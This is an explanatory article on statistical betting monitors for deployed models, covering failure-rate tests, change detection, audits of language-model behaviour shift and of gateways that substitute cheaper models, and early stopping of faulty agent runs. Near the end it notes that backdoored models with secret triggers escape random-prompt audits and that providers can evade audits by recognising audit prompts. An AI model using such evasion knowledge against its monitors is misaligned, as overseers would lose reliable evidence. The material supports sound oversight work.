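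More features do not always help, because the auditor has to learn more weights. Betting on only the most informative feature may be faster, but the auditor rarely knows which one that is. Antonov and colleagues therefore also give each feature its own bettor and average the bettors' wealth. On the Rossmann data they averaged 18 bettors, so if only one succeeded, it would need a wealth of up to 360 to bring the average to 20.

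Small counts require a different test. If a shop sells none of a product on 95% of days, the correct 90% forecast is zero, and demand exceeds it on 5% of days instead of 10%. A test of whether demand exceeds the forecast on exactly 10% of days would eventually reject this correct forecast, and such a test raised too many false alarms in simulations with low sales. Antonov and colleagues replace it with two betting games. The bet in the first is that demand exceeds the forecast on more than 10% of days, and the bet in the second is that demand is strictly below the forecast on more than 90% of days. The average wealth of the two games is a valid measure of evidence against the forecast.

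A team that monitors failures can use features in the same way, for example by letting λ depend on a question's topic, as long as it knows the topic before it sees the loss. The null hypothesis is then that the failure rate is at most 10% on every topic, which is stricter than a 10% limit overall. If the team accepts more failures on difficult topics, it can give each topic its own tolerated level εₜ and multiply the wealth by 1 + λₜ(zₜ − εₜ). The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the team sets these levels before it sees the losses.

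## What happens when the model changes late?

A betting monitor tends to lose wealth while the model behaves acceptably, and it has to win that wealth back before it can raise an alarm. In the running example, the team tolerates a failure rate of 10% and designs its bet to detect a rate of 20%. If the model fails on exactly 10% of its first 300 answers, log-wealth falls by an average of 0.0367 per answer and ends near −11, a wealth of about 0.000017. If the failure rate then jumps to 20%, log-wealth rises by an average of 0.0444 per answer. Climbing from −11 to the alarm threshold of 3 takes about 315 answers, compared with 67 if the model had failed at 20% from the start.

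Every further 100 answers before the change add about 83 answers to the detection delay. At 100 answers a day, if a model first exceeds its limit after a year within it, the change would go undetected for about 300 days. The delay is longer if the model failed less often before the change. If the failure rate had been 5% for the first 300 answers, the later jump to 20% would take about 590 answers to detect.

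A bettor that learns λ from past losses avoids most of this loss of wealth, since it stakes almost nothing while the observed failure rate is near 10%. However, the 300 good answers also hold down its estimate after the change. Even if its wealth were still 1 when the failure rate jumped, it would need about 165 more answers to bring that wealth to 20. The sliding windows of Timans and colleagues correct the estimate faster, but they do not restore lost wealth.

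### Opening a new bet before every answer

The team can instead open a new bet, with its own wealth of 1, before every answer. One of these bets then starts exactly when the violation does, so it has no earlier losses. Two classical procedures combine the bets. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up their wealth, and CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") takes the largest wealth of any single bet.

The team does not have to keep a separate account for each bet. Every open bet changes by the same factor, Fₜ = 1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε), so one number is enough for each procedure:

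- Shiryaev–Roberts: Sₜ = Fₜ × (Sₜ₋₁ + 1)
- CUSUM: Cₜ = Fₜ × max(Cₜ₋₁, 1)

Both statistics start at 0. The "+ 1" is the new bet's starting money. In CUSUM, a new bet replaces the best old one whenever the old one is below 1.

Suppose the fifteen answers from the earlier table, which include six failures, arrive after the 300 acceptable ones. The original bet's wealth rises only from 0.000017 to 0.0004. After the same answers, the CUSUM value is at least 25 and the Shiryaev–Roberts sum is at least 127.

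An alarm threshold of 20 is now far too low, because new money enters the game with every answer. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, work out what a threshold guarantees in this game. They define an e-detector as a non-negative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ

as long as the null hypothesis holds. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum meets this condition because τ bets have started by time τ, and each adds at most 1 to the expected total. If the alarm sounds when M reaches a threshold A, then M_τ is at least A at that moment, so E[τ] must also be at least A. This expected time to a false alarm is the average run length. A threshold of 1,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm.

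The classical procedures use likelihood ratios, and their usual theory requires a good model of the data before the change. The e-detector guarantee requires only valid bets, so losses may depend on one another and their distribution may vary, as in the single betting test. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much for a simple model. Their null hypothesis was an average margin of −1 or lower. Their e-detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

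The same threshold A is valid for CUSUM, but the largest bet can never exceed the sum of all bets, so with that threshold CUSUM never raises the alarm before the sum does. For example, if the bettor always stakes nothing, the sum grows by 1 per observation and eventually reaches A, while CUSUM stays at 1. A team that knows exactly how its acceptable model behaves can calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum for teams without that knowledge.

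If the team doesn't know how bad a violation will be, it can run several e-detectors with bets aimed at different failure rates and average them. The average is also an e-detector, but the maximum generally isn't, because taking the maximum amounts to picking the best bet in hindsight.

### A false alarm every year or two, or a lifetime limit?

The thresholds are easier to compare if the team opens one new bet each morning instead of one per answer. The same proof then applies with time counted in days, and a threshold of 365 guarantees an average wait of at least 365 days before a false alarm. For a model that fails on exactly 10% of answers, the average wait is between one and two years, because the failure that triggers the alarm can at most roughly double the sum. A false alarm will still come eventually, because each new bet is another chance to win by luck.

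To keep a 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm, the team can split a single starting wealth of 1 into shares and invest one each morning. The share for day d can be 1/(d(d + 1)), the same fraction that divided the error budget earlier. The combined expected wealth then never exceeds 1 under the null hypothesis, so the original threshold of 20 is valid again. Later shares are smaller and must grow more to reach it. The share invested on day 366 is about 1/134,000, so it must grow by a factor of about 2.7 million to reach 20 on its own.

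The table shows roughly how many answers each monitor needs to raise an alarm if the failure rate jumps from 10% to 20% at the start of a given day. For the restarted monitors, it counts only the bet opened that morning. Older and newer bets can only make the alarm come earlier.

| Start of violation | Single bet, 5% lifetime limit | Daily bets of 1, average run length of at least a year | Daily shares, 5% lifetime limit |
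|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 315 | 133 | 135 |
| Day 366 | 30,200 | 133 | 333 |
| Day 3,651 | 302,000 | 133 | 437 |

With equal daily bets, the delay does not depend on when the change comes, but with shrinking shares it grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so no single upper limit holds for all changes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) suggests shares proportional to 1/(d(1 + ln d)²), which shrink more slowly. In the example, they would reduce the delay for a change after ten years from 437 answers to 364, and increase the delay for a change on day 4 from 135 to 150.

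A monitor with an average run length of one year can still raise a false alarm in the first week. Saha and Ramdas prove that the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A, where A is the threshold. With A = 365, the bound for the first seven days is 7/365, or 1.9%. A team that wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year can set the threshold at 365/0.05 = 7,300. Detection then takes about 200 answers whenever the change comes, but the bound on the false-alarm probability rises to 50% over ten years.

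For a monitor that runs for years, equal bets will usually work better. A false alarm every year or two may take a day to investigate, whereas the lifetime limit on false alarms delays detection by about 200 answers for any violation that starts after the first year. If reviewers mark only ten answers a day, the failures continue for nearly three more weeks. Shrinking shares make sense when a single false alarm would have serious consequences, such as taking a product off the market. They are also the right choice if the alarm has to serve as evidence that the model broke its limit, because equal bets eventually raise an alarm even when the model stays within its limit, so their alarm is not a rejection at the 5% level.

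### Detecting any change in the failure rate

Sometimes the team has no tolerated failure rate and wants to know whether the rate has changed in either direction. Saha and Ramdas run a set of restarted bets against every possible constant rate and report the lowest of the resulting sums. While the rate stays at 10%, the sum for 10% tends to stay low, which keeps the reported number low too. After a jump to 20%, no constant rate fits the whole stream, because the answers from before the jump count against rates far from 10% and those from after it count against rates close to 10%.

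This monitor needs a long enough stable period before the change. If the failure rate rises to 20% before the first answer, the stream looks the same as that of a model that has always failed at 20%. Since 20% is itself an acceptable constant rate, a monitor with a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms must stay silent forever on at least 95% of streams that fail at 20% throughout. Saha and Ramdas show that such a monitor also has some chance of never detecting a jump to 20%, however long the stable period was, so its expected delay is infinite. They can therefore guarantee prompt detection only with high probability, not on average.

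### Betting that the order of the data matters

Conformal test martingales, which Podkopaev and Ramdas tried as an alternative to their own monitor, detect changes in a whole distribution. They bet that the data are not exchangeable, in other words that their order matters. The bettor does not see the observations themselves, only one number for each, a conformal p-value:

1. A score measures how unusual each case is. For a model that predicts a number, this can be the size of its error.
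2. The p-value of the newest case is the share of all cases so far, including the newest, whose score is higher. A random draw settles ties.
3. The bettor stakes money on the next p-value being small or large.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on small values can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1. If the model's errors suddenly become larger, small p-values become more common and the wealth grows. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the first attempt to detect changes this way dates from 2005.

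*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) suggests retraining a model when the wealth passes a threshold. In one of its tests, the wealth began to rise sharply soon after the change and eventually reached about 10⁷⁰. The wealth grew fastest for a neural network, the model whose accuracy fell most.

A conformal bettor can also lose its money before a late change. One common strategy, the composite jumper, divides the money equally among five bettors. Each splits its share among betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and moves some of it between these options at every step. The bettor that moves the most money returns to an even split every time, so its gains and losses cancel out and total wealth never falls below a fifth of the starting amount. Any growth after a change must come from the other four, and those that move money often can switch quickly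 to whichever bet has begun to win.

### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

Conformal martingales raise an alarm about any lasting change they can detect, even one that makes the model's task easier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adjusts to mild changes in a model's inputs. One of its examples is a hospital model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital doesn't need an alarm if younger patients arrive whose risk is easier to predict, but it does if the patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

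WATCH runs two conformal martingales side by side. The main one bets on the model's errors, and the other uses only the inputs. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier's output to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, then calculates the p-values from the weighted cases.

Suppose a model makes large errors on 10% of a hospital's young patients and 40% of its old ones. When half the patients were young, 25% of cases had large errors. If 90% of patients are now young, the figure drops to 13%, and a standard conformal martingale can grow by betting on the change. WATCH reweights the earlier cases so that young patients carry 90% of the weight. Large errors then make up 13% of the weighted earlier cases too, so the p-values stay evenly spread and the bets have no expected gain.

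If the weighting can't account for the new errors, the main martingale grows and WATCH raises an alarm. The input martingale then helps to find the cause:

- **Both martingales have grown.** The inputs have probably changed too much for the weighting to correct.
- **Only the main martingale has grown.** The relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed, as with the new microbe.

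This diagnosis is only a first guess. If the patients and the disease change together, both martingales grow, and the team could mistake a change in the disease for a change in the patients.

Prinster and colleagues first tested mild shifts on data about medical expenses, bicycle rentals and superconductors. In the medical data, patients became younger and better educated after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals, designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, then contained it more often. The standard martingale still raised an alarm on average. WATCH did not raise an alarm on average, and it narrowed the intervals while keeping their coverage at 90%.

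They then changed the relation between inputs and correct answers after 100 cases. The table gives the average delay, in observations, for WATCH and for Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which here tracked how often the prediction intervals missed the true value.

| Data | WATCH, 1% lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% lifetime limit | WATCH, average run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average run length 20,000 |
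|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as the other monitor under the lifetime limit, but much of that advantage disappeared when both used restarts. The monitors also detect different things. WATCH can respond to any change in the distribution of errors, while the other monitor needs evidence that the intervals miss more often than before. Restarts shortened WATCH's delay by 12% to 18%, even though they raised its alarm threshold from 100 to 20,000.

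On images, the results depended on how severe the shift was. Prinster and colleagues brightened some photographs in a standard test set. When the brightening was slight and more than half of the images were unchanged, the standard martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. Both raised alarms when the brightening was strongest and only 30% of the images were unchanged. Across many kinds of slight distortion, WATCH averaged fewer unnecessary alarms than the standard martingale (12.2 compared with 34.3) but missed slightly more real problems (6.6 compared with 5.9).

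WATCH's false-alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The first four versions of the paper stated an incorrect theorem, and a review of the proofs with the language model Claude Opus 5 revealed the error. The corrected theorem requires that each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. The shifts that WATCH is designed for meet this condition, but the software takes a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. Once it starts to adapt, it compares all new cases with the same fixed set of old ones, so the p-values are no longer independent. The guarantee still holds if the team draws a fresh comparison set for every case, or if the fixed set is so large that it matches the true distribution of scores.

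The limit also assumes that the classifier's weights are correct. In one simulation, a simple classifier could not separate the old inputs from the new, and WATCH raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals had become more reliable. With a more flexible classifier, WATCH raised no alarm on the same data. After an alarm, a team should check the classifier as well as the model. The team also needs correct labels for recent cases, because only the input martingale works without them.

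## How can an auditor tell that a language model's behaviour has changed?

An auditor may not have set a tolerable failure rate and may only want to know whether a language model still behaves as it did when it was approved. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two such cases. In one, a company trains its model further on certain tasks and worries about side effects elsewhere. In the other, a regulator has certified a model and can now reach it only through an API, the interface programs use to send prompts and receive outputs.

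In both cases the auditor can compare two models, the approved one (the reference) and the current one:

1. Draw a prompt at random and send it to both models.
2. Rate both outputs with the same scoring function, for example a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Call the reference model's score x and the current model's score y.
3. Test the null hypothesis that x and y have the same distribution.

Comparing distributions reveals more than comparing averages. A model that scores 0.1 for toxicity on every answer has the same average as one that scores 0 on nine answers out of ten and 1 on the other, but the second model is much more worrying.

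### Betting that two models differ

Before each pair of scores arrives, the bettor chooses a function g that gives high values to scores typical of the reference model and low values to scores typical of the current one. The wealth then changes to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + g(xₜ) − g(yₜ)).

If the two distributions are the same, g(x) and g(y) have the same average, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. This holds even though both models answer the same prompt and may do poorly on the same prompts, because the average of a difference depends only on the two separate averages. The bettor may learn g from earlier pairs but not from the current pair. The prompts should also come in random order, because if the auditor sorts them by topic, two models with the same overall distribution can still differ on the next prompt.

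Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) developed this approach in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*. In their version, g is a running estimate of the function that best separates the two distributions, and a separate betting fraction λ multiplies the difference g(x) − g(y).

Suppose the reference model fails on 10% of prompts and the current one on 20%. The bettor sets g to 0.19 for a pass and −0.19 for a failure. The wealth grows by 38% when only the current model fails, shrinks by 38% when only the reference model fails, and otherwise stays the same. If the two models fail independently, the first event has a probability of 18% and the second 8%, and reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 150 prompts. A test against a known limit of 10% needed 67, with one output per prompt instead of two. Giving both models the same prompts can remove much of this difference. If the current model fails on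 every prompt the reference model fails on, and on another 10% of prompts, the same g needs about 93 prompts, and larger bets can bring this below 50.

### Letting a neural network choose the bet

For complicated scores, the auditor may not know what g should look like. Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2024), in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, use a neural network for g and process the data in batches:

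1. Multiply the wealth by 1 + g(x) − g(y) for every pair in the new batch, using the network trained on earlier batches.
2. Raise the alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α.
3. Otherwise, add the batch to the training data and retrain the network to maximise the sum of ln(1 + g(x) − g(y)) over all pairs so far.

The network is trained to maximise the log-wealth that its bets would have produced on past data. If it overfits, its bets do well on those data but lose wealth on the next batch, so poor training delays the alarm but does not cause false alarms.

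The network's outputs must stay between −q and q, for some q below 1/2. Each factor is then at least 1 − 2q, which is positive, so no pair of scores can bankrupt the bettor. The auditor must also be able to multiply the whole network by any number c between −1 and 1. This scaling replaces the betting fraction. For a small c, the growth rate is approximately

c × (average of g(x) − g(y)) − ½c² × (average of its square).

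When c is small enough, the first term outweighs the second, so any network that gives the two models different averages can be scaled to make money in the long run.

Training still has to find such a network. Pandeva and colleagues prove that the test is certain to detect a difference if the network's expected growth rate eventually stays above a bound proportional to √(ln t / t), where t is the number of batches. This bound shrinks to zero, so any network that settles at a positive growth rate meets the condition. If the network gets stuck without finding the difference, it fails the condition and the test may never raise an alarm. The result also gives no limit on how long detection takes.

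When g and λ are separate, the usual strategies set λ, the size of the bet, according to the bettor's past results. The early results understate what the present g can earn, because they came from versions of g that had seen only a handful of pairs. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, instead set λ by leaving out each past pair in turn, learning g from the others and checking how it would have done on the missing pair. These estimates are noisy early on, so the method also reduces the bet while the uncertainty is large. Their tests were more powerful than those with earlier betting strategies on a variety of real and simulated problems.

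### Tolerating small differences

With enough prompts, a test for any difference will also detect trivial ones. Richter and colleagues therefore let the auditor set a tolerance ε. They define the distance between two score distributions as the largest average of g(x) − g(y) that any permitted network can achieve. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most ε, and each factor becomes

(1 + g(x) − g(y)) / exp(ε).

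Under the null hypothesis, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε never exceeds exp(ε), the factor averages at most 1, so it is an e-value and Ville's inequality still applies.

The division lowers the bettor's log-wealth by ε on every prompt, so the alarm is certain only if the growth rate without the division exceeds ε. Random variation in the scores keeps that growth rate below the distance, so a distance greater than ε is not always enough, contrary to what Richter and colleagues state. Suppose the reference model fails on 10% of prompts, ε is 0.05 and q is close to 1/2. The auditor then tolerates a failure rate of up to about 15%. If the current model fails independently on 20%, the distance is 0.10, twice the tolerance, but the best growth rate without the division is only 0.02, so wealth shrinks by about 3% per prompt after the division. The bettor could expect to profit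 only if the current model failed on more than about 27% of prompts.

A factor of the form 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y) − ε), like the one in the earlier tests of a model's risk, avoids this problem. It also averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and with a small enough λ it can make the wealth grow at any distance above ε. At a failure rate of 20%, the wealth would reach 20 after about 600 prompts.

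### Experiments on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 1.1 and Mistral (7 billion each), all small open models from 2023 and 2024. They removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved 10 altered versions of each model during the fine-tuning. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the outputs. They ran the test 48 times on each altered version, using up to 2,000 prompts per run in batches of 100, with α at 5% and no tolerance.

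The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the versions closest to the original Llama 3. It needed fewer prompts, often only a few hundred, for versions that differed more from the original. To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. This is weak evidence because each model had only 24 runs, and even 24 runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of 11%. The assurance that false alarms are rare therefore comes mainly from the proof.

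The same applies to their comparison with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for whether two samples have the same distribution. They repeated this test after every 25 prompts, and it raised two false alarms in 24 runs for Llama 3, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. The betting test raised one in total. Repeated testing at a 5% level should have produced more false alarms. The shared prompts probably kept the number low, because the standard test assumes independent samples and raises alarms too rarely when the two models' scores rise and fall together.

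Another experiment used five versions of Llama 3, each trained on a different group of harmless tasks, such as translation or describing program code. All five became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. With the tolerance ε set to 0.0038, the distance that different sampling settings alone produced in Llama 3, the test detected all five changes in every run. It detected them less often as ε approached the true distance. For one version, the test raised alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances above the estimated distance. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise at least 3 alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so chance may explain this.

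The estimated distance could also have been too low, because it comes from a trained network, while the definition refers to the best possible one. For heavily altered models, the estimates were still rising when the data ran out. An auditor who sets ε from such an estimate may get alarms about changes they meant to accept.

The translation experiment shows how much the test's result depends on ε. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model of the same size, and scored translations by their overlap with a human translation. They set ε to 0.0072, the distance they measured between Llama 3 with and without a few examples in its prompt. Aya scored 0.30 on average and Llama 3 scored 0.17. After 100 prompts, the test had detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs.

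With larger versions of both models, adding examples changed Llama 3 much more, so the same procedure gave a tolerance ε of 0.0604. The test then found no difference in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average was still about 50% higher. Over 600 prompts, this tolerance reduces the bettor's log-wealth by 36, so the failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that the two models translate equally well.

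### Is the provider serving the advertised model?

Many customers reach language models through gateways, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A gateway can save money by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS that needs only the returned text. The auditor asks for random digits or bits, because each model's attempts at randomness have their own patterns. A classifier then scores how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model.

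IRIS is a fixed-sample test. A small trial on known models determines how many queries the audit needs, and the auditor fixes that number before contacting the gateway. Zhang and colleagues prefer this because it lets a customer know the price of an audit in advance. They also tried a betting test on the same scores, with α at 5% and at most 200 queries. The advertised model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

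| What replaced the advertised model | Detected within 200 queries (30% of traffic swapped) | Average queries, 30% swapped | Average queries, all swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another size from the same family | over 99% | 28 | 8 |
| A distinct model | over 99% | 68 | 17 |
| The same model at a slightly different temperature | 0.95% | almost never stops | – |

With 30% of traffic swapped, the betting test needed about as many queries as the fixed budget, and somewhat more in the easiest cases. It raised false alarms on 0.45% of honest streams, compared with 2.35% for Wald's sequential test. In the hardest case, its detection rate was barely higher than its false-alarm rate. This low detection rate may be what a customer wants, since Zhang and colleagues do not regard a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the outputs are, as cheating.

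Sending 30% of the traffic to a substitute model, instead of all of it, multiplied the number of queries the audit needed by 3.5 to 4, close to 1/0.3. The number grows in inverse proportion to the substitute's share when the substitute often gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, halving the share quadruples the number of queries instead of doubling it. Among 272 pairings of 17 commercial and open models, 54 were too similar for the audit to handle, including pairings of closely related models within the GPT-4 and Qwen3 families.

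A detected difference does not prove that the gateway swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same open models, apparently because the providers differed in numerical precision and software. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found the same problem with a fixed-sample audit of 250 requests. The audit detected most substitutions among 16 models, including gpt-6-luna and claude-sonnet-5.5, and cost less than five cents in the cases they priced. But for some models, even a minor change to the settings led to a rejection.

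### Choosing the scores and prompts

The test can only detect changes that alter the scores, so an auditor who measures toxicity will not notice that a model has become worse at arithmetic. Richter and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable scoring function yet for behaviours such as deception. An imperfect score can still be useful. When they added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. A consistent bias, such as rating every output 20% too high, does little harm because it affects both models. An auditor can also give the network scores for several behaviours at once, but setting a separate tolerance for each behaviour requires separate tests and a correction for the number of tests.

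An alarm doesn't show whether the model has improved or deteriorated. For example, the test reacted to Aya because Aya translated better. An auditor who cares only about deterioration can require that g never increase as the score gets worse. Then, if the current model's scores have shifted only towards better values, g(y) is at least as large as g(x) on average, so the bettor can't expect to profit from the improvement.

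The choice of prompt matters as much as the choice of score. When Zhang and colleagues asked for certain longer random sequences, one answer was enough to rank a substitute as more suspicious than the advertised model at least 95% of the time, but when they asked for a single coin toss, even 48 answers were not enough. Ordinary text can be even less informative. A simple classifier that read normal completions from nine providers identified the provider correctly at most 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which several next words are nearly equally likely, so that a small change in the model can make a different word the most likely.

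Random prompts can miss changes that affect very few inputs. If a model has a backdoor, meaning that it misbehaves only after a secret trigger phrase, the prompts will almost never contain the phrase and the scores will look unchanged. A dishonest provider can also hide a change on purpose by recognising audit prompts and sending only those to the advertised model. The null hypothesis is then true for every prompt in the audit, and no number of queries will reveal the change. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues reworded their requests for random bits in four ways, but a simple text classifier still recognised three of them.

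### When the old model is no longer available

A provider may retire or alter the old model before anyone thinks to compare it with the new one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined a dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The measured effect of an elite education on the amounts the model chose to invest fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. After correcting for nine comparisons and accounting for repeated use of the same names, no individual change was significant, including this one. More data from 2025 might have shown whether the changes were real, but nobody could collect it any longer.

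An auditor can store the old model's outputs while it is still running. Keeping the outputs themselves is better than keeping only their scores, because a judge model can change too, as Li's study of drifting judges found. The auditor can then rate old and new outputs with the same version of the judge.

Reusing stored outputs weakens the guarantee, however. If the stored set happens to be unusual, every later comparison with it looks suspicious, so an auditor can't safely multiply the resulting e-values. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) reuse a stored set in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their monitor sends 800 short requests to commercial APIs every few hours and compares the answers with the first set it collected. It turns each comparison into a p-value and accumulates the evidence with e-values. In trials, it detected a change of model, software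 or numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a failure.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace the reference model's score in the bet with an average over m stored outputs:

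1 + λ × (f(new output) − average of f over the stored outputs).

The function f should be high for outputs typical of a change. The bettor can adapt it to everything seen in the stream so far, but must not look at the stored outputs when choosing it. The monitor opens a new bet at every step, like the restarted monitors described earlier, so its guarantee concerns the average run length. The guarantee is approximate and becomes exact as m grows. For example, if a model fails on 10% of outputs, a stored set of 30 has an 18% chance of containing at most one failure. In that case, a bettor betting on failures would profit steadily even if the model had not changed.

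Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that 30 stored outputs kept the average run length under control in their experiments, although a few very long runs can offset many short ones in an average. On three real streams of text or images, including one from software that writes up medical visits, monitors that kept learning f detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed f at the same false-alarm level. When the change was simple enough to describe in words, the fastest monitors checked for concepts suggested by a language model.

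## Can the same test stop a single faulty output?

A betting monitor can also watch a single answer while the model is producing it. The stream is then the steps of one run, such as the lines of a mathematical solution or an agent's tool calls, and the null hypothesis is that the run will end well. An alarm lets the team stop a failing run early, which saves computation and can prevent harm. The limit α now applies to each run separately, so at α = 5% the monitor may stop up to one in twenty successful runs for as long as it is in use.

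Nobody knows whether a run has failed until it ends, so the bettor needs something to bet on before then. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of a verifier, a second model that rates each step as it appears. The verifier can be a language model that estimates the probability of success, or a process reward model trained to judge individual reasoning steps.

Stopping every run with a low score does not control false alarms, even if the scores are accurate probabilities. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Among 10,000 runs, about 50 in each group would succeed. A team that stops all runs with a chance below 1% therefore stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

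### From scores to wealth

E-valuator compares how probable the scores are in failed and in successful runs. If p₀ is the density of score sequences in failed runs and p₁ their density in successful runs, the wealth after step t is

Mₜ = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / p₁(s₁, …, sₜ).

This is a likelihood ratio, and a test martingale if the run is going to succeed. Suppose the verifier only marks steps as suspicious or not, and independently marks 20% of steps in successful runs and 50% in failed ones. Each marked step multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each unmarked step multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

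Real scores are more complicated, and the team has to learn the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step t, Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier on the runs that lasted at least that long. It estimates the probability f that a run with these scores will succeed. If a share π of all past runs succeeded, the estimated wealth is

M̂ₜ = (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π).

For example, if 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the wealth is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

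### Two ways to set the threshold

The simpler version of E-valuator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the densities are correct, Ville's inequality limits false alarms however long the run lasts. But short runs rarely reach this threshold. In the example with suspicious steps, the wealth after three steps is at most 2.5³ ≈ 15.6. At α = 5% the threshold is 20, so the monitor never raises an alarm in a run of three steps.

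The other version takes its threshold from past runs that the classifiers have not seen:

1. For each successful run in this held-out set, record the highest wealth it reached at any step.
2. Sort these values and choose one of the highest as the threshold, so that with probability at least 1 − δ the false-alarm rate on future runs is at most α.

With α and δ both at 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, and with 200 the threshold is the fifth-highest value. For the three-step runs, a large held-out set would give a threshold of 6.25, which a run reaches if its first two steps are both suspicious. The monitor would then stop 25% of failed runs and 4% of successful ones.

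The held-out version no longer depends on betting, since any other score could replace the wealth. Its guarantee requires only that past and future successful runs come from the same distribution. Checking after every step does not weaken it, because the highest wealth in a run already covers all of that run's checks, so each past run counts as one observation.

### How well E-valuator worked

Sadhuka and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics problems, general and medical questions, and chess games. They calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest, and found that a couple of hundred calibration runs were enough. Both versions kept false alarms within the limit on all the language tasks. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with α at 50%.

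| Method | False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier score, stopped below 0.5 | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, held-out threshold | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, 1/α threshold | 21% | 62% |

Few teams would accept a 50% limit, but it shows the difference between the versions clearly. The gap was larger on medical questions, where runs averaged only 2.4 steps. There the 1/α version stopped 4.5% of successful runs, although the limit allowed 50%.

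Stopping runs early also saved computation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator used 81% of the original tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. Skipping 19% of the problems at random would save about as many tokens and leave accuracy at about 47%, so E-valuator's advantage was only about three percentage points. Stopping runs based on the verifier's score alone was worse than random skipping. It needed more than 95% of the tokens to reach 50% accuracy, because it stopped the failing runs too late.

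### A single threshold on the raw score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor. It raises the alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below one fixed threshold, the same at every step. They set this threshold with conformal risk control, which needs only a batch of labelled past runs. If n of these runs were successful and a candidate threshold would have stopped k of them, the method accepts the threshold if

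(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and then uses the highest threshold it accepts. With 99 successful runs and α at 5%, the threshold may stop at most four of them.

The guarantee holds on average over all the batches the team might have collected. A single batch of 99 has about a 44% chance of producing a threshold that stops more than 5% of future successful runs. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter variant that, like E-valuator's held-out version, keeps the false-alarm rate below α with a chosen probability. With 99 successful runs and a chosen probability of 95%, an exact calculation would allow the threshold to stop only one of those runs.

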